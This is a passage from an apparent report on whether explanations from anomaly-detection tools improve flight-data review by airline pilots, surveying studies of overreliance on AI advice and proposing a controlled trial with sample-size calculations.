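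The score is also less useful for flights. Fraud analysts saw scores from across the middle band, which helped them separate riskier payments from safer ones. Oehling and Barry's flags all scored between 0.99 and 1, so their pilots could learn almost nothing from the score. Explanations might therefore help people reviewing flights, even if they add little for fraud analysts who already have an informative score.

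Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that explanations failed partly because the model relied on the same signals that analysts already checked. This may hold for familiar problems such as late flaps. It is less likely to hold when two engine readings each look normal but conflict with each other, because a pilot might never think to compare them.

Other differences make the evidence for explanations harder to apply. A fraud usually comes to light when the cardholder disputes the charge, and Microsoft's experts could examine an email until they were sure of their judgment. A flight that landed safely may still have been dangerous, and Li's four pilots often disagreed about which flights were hazards. A trial in aviation would probably have to measure agreement with a panel of experts, so a reviewer who noticed something the panel had missed would be marked wrong. In daily work, reviewers would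 also struggle to learn which explanations to ignore, because they seldom find out when they have wrongly dismissed a flight.

Significant flights are also rare. A simple trial would need about 100 of them in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90 to 75 per cent. If 17 per cent of flags were significant, as at Denver, each condition would require nearly 600 flags and about 130 hours of reviewing. Oehling and Barry's model found only 22 significant flights in three years of data. Researchers could add more significant flights to the sample, but the fraud studies reached different results with artificial and real fraud rates. Reviewers who see a serious case every few minutes may judge differently from those who see one a month.

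In the phishing trial, performance dropped when the software wrongly called an email harmless, and this result seems the most likely to carry over to flight review. A reviewer who reads that a flight was "unusual because of a routine change of runway" has a similar reason to stop looking, even in a longer review. The risk of stopping too early is greatest in systems that explain why a flight can be dismissed.

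### Where explanations are most likely to help

Explanations are most likely to improve flight review when most of the work is searching the data. Of Oehling and Barry's 134 flags, 27 came from data errors that were obvious to anyone who looked at the right trace. If each flag took 13 minutes to review, as at Denver, all 134 would take 29 hours. An explanation that pointed the reviewer to the faulty trace might cut those 27 reviews to a minute each, saving over five hours, or nearly a fifth of the total. This is an upper estimate, because pilots may already clear such errors quickly, but the reviewer can check the fault directly and has little need to trust the explanation.

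Explanations could also help reviewers catch more significant flights by bringing together traces that look normal separately. Some of the human evidence supports this. SHAP drew students' attention to facts they would have missed, and *ContextBuddy* made non-experts faster and more accurate by choosing what to show them. The fraud analysts also saw some value in being pointed to the right data, though their decisions did not improve.

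There is much less reason to expect explanations to improve judgements of severity, which often depend on facts that the explanation leaves out, such as the wind shift on the flight from Birmingham.

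## Whether explanations raise trust without improving judgement

Reviewers may like a tool better once it explains its flags, and agree with it more often, without judging flights any better. Many researchers who have tested explanations on people suspect this is the usual result. A study has to measure trust, agreement and correct reliance separately to find out whether this has happened.

### Trust, agreement and correct reliance

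Stated trust is how much reviewers say they trust a tool, usually on a rating scale. Agreement is how often their decisions match its advice. Correct reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction mathematically. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows a recommendation, and separately measures the losses from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

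A flag without an explanation marks a flight only as unusual, so it gives a reviewer little to agree with. An explanation often amounts to advice. For example, "lost separation" suggests escalating the flight, and "routine change of runway" suggests dismissing it. Suppose a tool gives such advice on 100 flags and is correct on 75 of them. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
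|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 75 | 60 (80%) | 66 (88%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 25 | 15 (60%) | 9 (36%) |
| Decisions that agree with the tool, of 100 | 70 | 82 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 75 | 75 |

Agreement rises by 12 points and accuracy stays the same, because the reviewers accept six more pieces of good advice and six more of bad. If the tool were right 90 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 78 to about 83 per cent, even though reviewers would still be worse at catching its mistakes. A rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show better judgement.

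If reviewers read every flag as advice to escalate, the same shift could make their decisions much less accurate. Only 16 per cent of Oehling and Barry's flags were safety-relevant, and at that rate accuracy would fall by about 19 points.

### The experiments behind the sceptical view

Early studies often reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the model's help, while the model alone spotted them 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would therefore have raised their score.

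Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each version of the experiment had about 100 participants. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

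On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and with an explanation of the answer added, the figure was 88 per cent. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from adding explanations on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer tended to improve people's accuracy when the model was right and reduce it when the model was wrong.

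Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI's assistance useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57 per cent when it came with only the model's confidence. The gaps were wider on the other two tasks. Contrary to the sceptical view, explanations on the book reviews raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

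Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interruptions meant to make people think before accepting an AI's explained suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

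| | No AI | Explained suggestion shown at once | Explained suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but on cases the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The three kinds of forcing gave similar results, so the benefit may not be specific to deciding first. People who said they trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

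This experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the wrong advice alone may have caused the drop from 49 to 8 per cent.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

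More encouragingly for flight review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, though it fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own opinion. Review pilots know far more than an anomaly detector about what makes an approach dangerous, so they may be better than crowd workers at resisting bad advice. Few of these experiments resemble flight review closely enough to confirm that.

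### What newer studies add

The older experiments mostly used highlighted words, feature lists and models that could not write. Language models can explain an answer in fluent paragraphs, and 2026 research on these models partly replicates the earlier results.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether people earned more than a certain income and whether pupils would pass a class. The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive paragraph explaining it. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, but participants agreed with the predictions more often, most clearly when the explanation was neutral. The extremely persuasive version seems to have put some people off.

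When Marusich and colleagues separated the model's right and wrong predictions, they found that much of the extra agreement was with the wrong ones. They did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Even so, an airline should not assume that plain wording makes a written explanation safe.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that written explanations slightly improved accuracy when 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. People accepted right advice 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, accuracy was about three points higher with explanations, at 65 per cent compared with 62. The gain came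 from following a mostly reliable AI more often, with no sign that people got better at spotting its errors.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the car's specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people accepted correct advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time instead of 70.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent instead of 37.5). The researchers had set up the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing them made no difference.

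Flight data displays could easily have the same effect. Suppose a screen shows that both an anomaly detector and a fleet comparison flagged an aircraft's speed as unusual. Both results rely on the same airspeed recording, so one faulty sensor would distort them both, yet they look like independent evidence.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, partly reverses their 2024 meta-analysis. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. But this time the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

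That result could mean that newer explanations are better, or only that people agree more with a stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching improvement over the better of the human or the AI working alone. They call the comparison exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

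### Why an explanation might persuade without informing

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content. For example, a review pilot might have seen ten good charts, each correctly linking a flagged approach to height, speed or late flaps. The eleventh attributes most of the score to the aircraft's angle to the runway. Because it has the same neat bars and technical terms, the pilot accepts it and starts wondering why the crew flew such an odd approach. But the recorded track had dropped to zero for two seconds, a data error the pilot would have seen by checking the trace.

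Another possible reason is that explanations can take too much effort to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will skip it. A pilot can check "the flaps reached their landing setting at 400 feet" by opening two traces. Checking "an unusual combination of 14 parameters between eight and three miles" could take most of the time of a normal review, so a pilot with a dozen more flags to review has good reason to take it on trust.

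A third problem is that a plausible story can be made to fit almost any rare flight. For example, a language model given the parameters listed for the Flint flight in the Malta study might well write that the crew had rushed the approach and configured late, when the aircraft had simply arrived from another direction.

A false story of this kind is hard to reject because the reviewer can find some support for it, since even an ordinary flight strays outside a few of its normal bands. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that an explanation matching what people already believe can strengthen that belief, while people may explain away one that doesn't. A pilot who thinks crews often rush at Detroit would accept the Flint story more readily than one who knows the arrival routes.

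### Why trust still matters

Distrust can also do harm. Of the 22 safety-relevant flights that Oehling and Barry's model flagged, 17 were new to the airline. If the review pilots had stopped opening the model's flags after a few turned out to be sensor errors, the airline would have missed all 17. An explanation that kept the pilots reviewing flags would have been useful even if they learned nothing from it about any single flight.

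*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that supporting explanations help most when a person's trust is low, because they stop the person from ignoring good advice without causing an equal rise in overreliance. An airline might therefore want fuller explanations when it introduces a tool, or after a run of false alarms.

However, reviewers can trust a tool enough to open its flags without believing its explanation for a particular flight. An airline can encourage them to open flags without encouraging them to accept every explanation by publishing a record, such as "pilots confirmed 46 of the last 50 flags that the tool attributed to sensor faults". Reviewers can also use such a record to see which explanations to doubt, and the fraud analysts in the earlier trials had asked for one.

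### Explanations that are cheap to check

The best experimental support for explanations comes from five maze-solving studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the right one, and it was correct 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

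In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to read and when people earned more for correct answers.

Fok and Weld think that, as a general rule, explanations improve decisions only when they help a person verify the answer. They reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The explanation allowed verification in five, and explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone only in those five. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

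For a flagged flight, the closest equivalent to a highlighted route through a maze is a link that opens the right trace at the right second. If the tool reports that the recorded track dropped to zero, the reviewer will see at once whether it did. An explanation that wrongly attributes the flag to a healthy sensor is harder to catch, because the error is not as visible as a route that crosses a wall.

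It is also easier to confirm a problem on a flight than to rule one out. A reviewer can confirm a late flap setting in seconds, but can't confirm from any single trace that a flight was harmless. Quick checks therefore protect much less against wrongly dismissing a flight than against wrongly flagging one.

### What people in aviation report

Evidence from aviation is thin, and most of it concerns trust. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers watch two types of software agent handle simulated traffic. The controllers found it somewhat helpful to see how the agents made decisions, and Procter and colleagues call this an essential foundation for trust. But trust also depended on whether the agents' actions made sense in live operations and looked professionally competent. These preliminary findings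 do not show whether the controllers got better at noticing an agent's mistakes.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British controllers and trainees, describes trust as something people build and maintain through daily work in a wider system. Review pilots may likewise learn more about a tool from a colleague who has used it for a year than from its display.

Some developers treat trust as a goal. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti and Gigante (2026) add explanations to a tool that guides aircraft en route, partly so that controllers will trust it. They leave tests in more realistic traffic for later. Such a tool could gain controllers' trust without improving their decisions.

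Operators have started to describe the opposite risk, that people will trust AI too much. AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) reports on a panel where Matt Liotta of the charter company FlyExclusive called complacency the bigger danger. He said people double-check AI at first, and then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right", until someone else finds the error. He was talking about AI in general, not flight data monitoring, and his company still relies on an AI forecasting tool.

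His warning probably applies most to tools that advise reviewers to dismiss flags. Most flags are harmless, so such a tool could be right 95 times in 100, which would give reviewers good reason to stop checking it. They could then miss the other five flights, which are the ones the airline most needs them to catch.

### Making reviewers think before they agree

Cognitive forcing should be familiar to pilots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists as one example. A flight safety office could ask reviewers to record a provisional judgement before they open the explanation.

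Making reviewers decide before they see an explanation has two drawbacks. People tend to dislike the designs that reduce overreliance most, so busy reviewers might type "harmless" every time just to reach the next screen. Reviewers also have to search the traces unaided, and explanations seem most useful for that search. One compromise is to show the relevant traces and times immediately, but withhold any account of what happened and any suggested verdict until the reviewer has made a provisional decision.

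Another option is for the software to present the case against its own recommendation. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI in the role of devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. For flights, the tool could give the most plausible harmless explanation for each one it recommends escalating and the most plausible worrying explanation for each one it recommends dismissing. Reviewers would probably escalate more harmless flights, which may be acceptable if the airline is more concerned about missed problems than false alarms.

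Bansal and colleagues tried a less intrusive approach, in which the software explained the alternative answer only when the model was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful answers but did not significantly improve accuracy. Making reviewers suspicious of an explanation does not give them information they lack, such as a wind report.

### A trial for a flight safety office

An airline could have reviewers judge the same flights with and without explanations, to test whether the explanations improve their judgement or only make them agree with the model more often. The trial should use closed cases, so that no decision affects a current crew or aircraft.

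1. A panel of experienced review pilots, who take no other part, decides which flights were operationally significant. They see the recordings, the weather and anything the gatekeeper can release, but not the tool's explanations. Each gives a verdict before they discuss it, because Li's pilots often disagreed.
2. Every reviewer judges every flight once. For each flight, chance decides which half of the reviewers see an explanation.
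3. About one explanation in ten is deliberately wrong. Some make a significant flight look routine, and others make a harmless one look dangerous. Reviewers know that some explanations may be wrong, but not which.
4. The software records each verdict, the time it took and the traces the reviewer opened. Reviewers also rate their confidence in each verdict and, at the end, their trust in the tool.

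Some experiments show people the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals information in stages like this to separate their effects. In a flight trial, asking for a verdict at each stage would also make reviewers decide before they see the explanation, which could itself reduce overreliance. It is safer to show them everything at once, as they would see it at work, and to test staged displays separately.

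If reviewers' trust and agreement rise whether the explanation is right or wrong, the explanations mainly persuade. If reviewers catch more significant flights with right explanations and no fewer with wrong ones, their judgement has improved. The result may well be mixed. Suppose right explanations raise the share of significant flights caught by 10 percentage points and wrong ones lower it by 25. The airline then catches more of these flights overall only if fewer than about 29 per cent of its explanations for them are wrong.

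The main obstacle is the number of significant flights. Suppose the airline wants to detect a rise in catches from 70 to 80 per cent. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level (which gives the 1.96) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the 0.84), each condition needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290 judgements

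Ten reviewers could supply these by each judging 58 significant flights, half of them with explanations. At Oehling and Barry's rate of 22 in three years, one airline would need about eight years to collect 58, so several would have to pool their data. If 17 per cent of the flags were significant, as at Denver, each reviewer would have to judge about 340 flags. At 13 minutes a flag, that would take about 74 hours.

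The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, but when a few analysts make them all, the judgements are correlated because a strict analyst is strict on every flight. Suppose different analysts work in each condition, each judges 29 significant flights, and judgements by the same analyst have a correlation of 0.05. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4, so each condition needs about 700 judgements from 24 analysts. Ten analysts per condition would not be enough however many flights they judged, because they would provide at most as much information as 200 independent judgements.

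Having every reviewer work in both conditions avoids much of this problem, since a strict reviewer is strict in both. But some reviewers may respond to explanations more than others, and ten people give only a rough idea of how much their responses vary, so the figure of 290 is best treated as a minimum.

Testing for harm would take far fewer flights. In the phishing trial, false reassurance from the software lowered analysts' detection rate by 29 points. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 80 to 55 per cent would take about 51 judgements per condition. Ten reviewers could provide these by each judging about ten significant flights, half of them with a falsely reassuring explanation. An airline could run this test first, before it lets a tool explain why flights are safe to dismiss.
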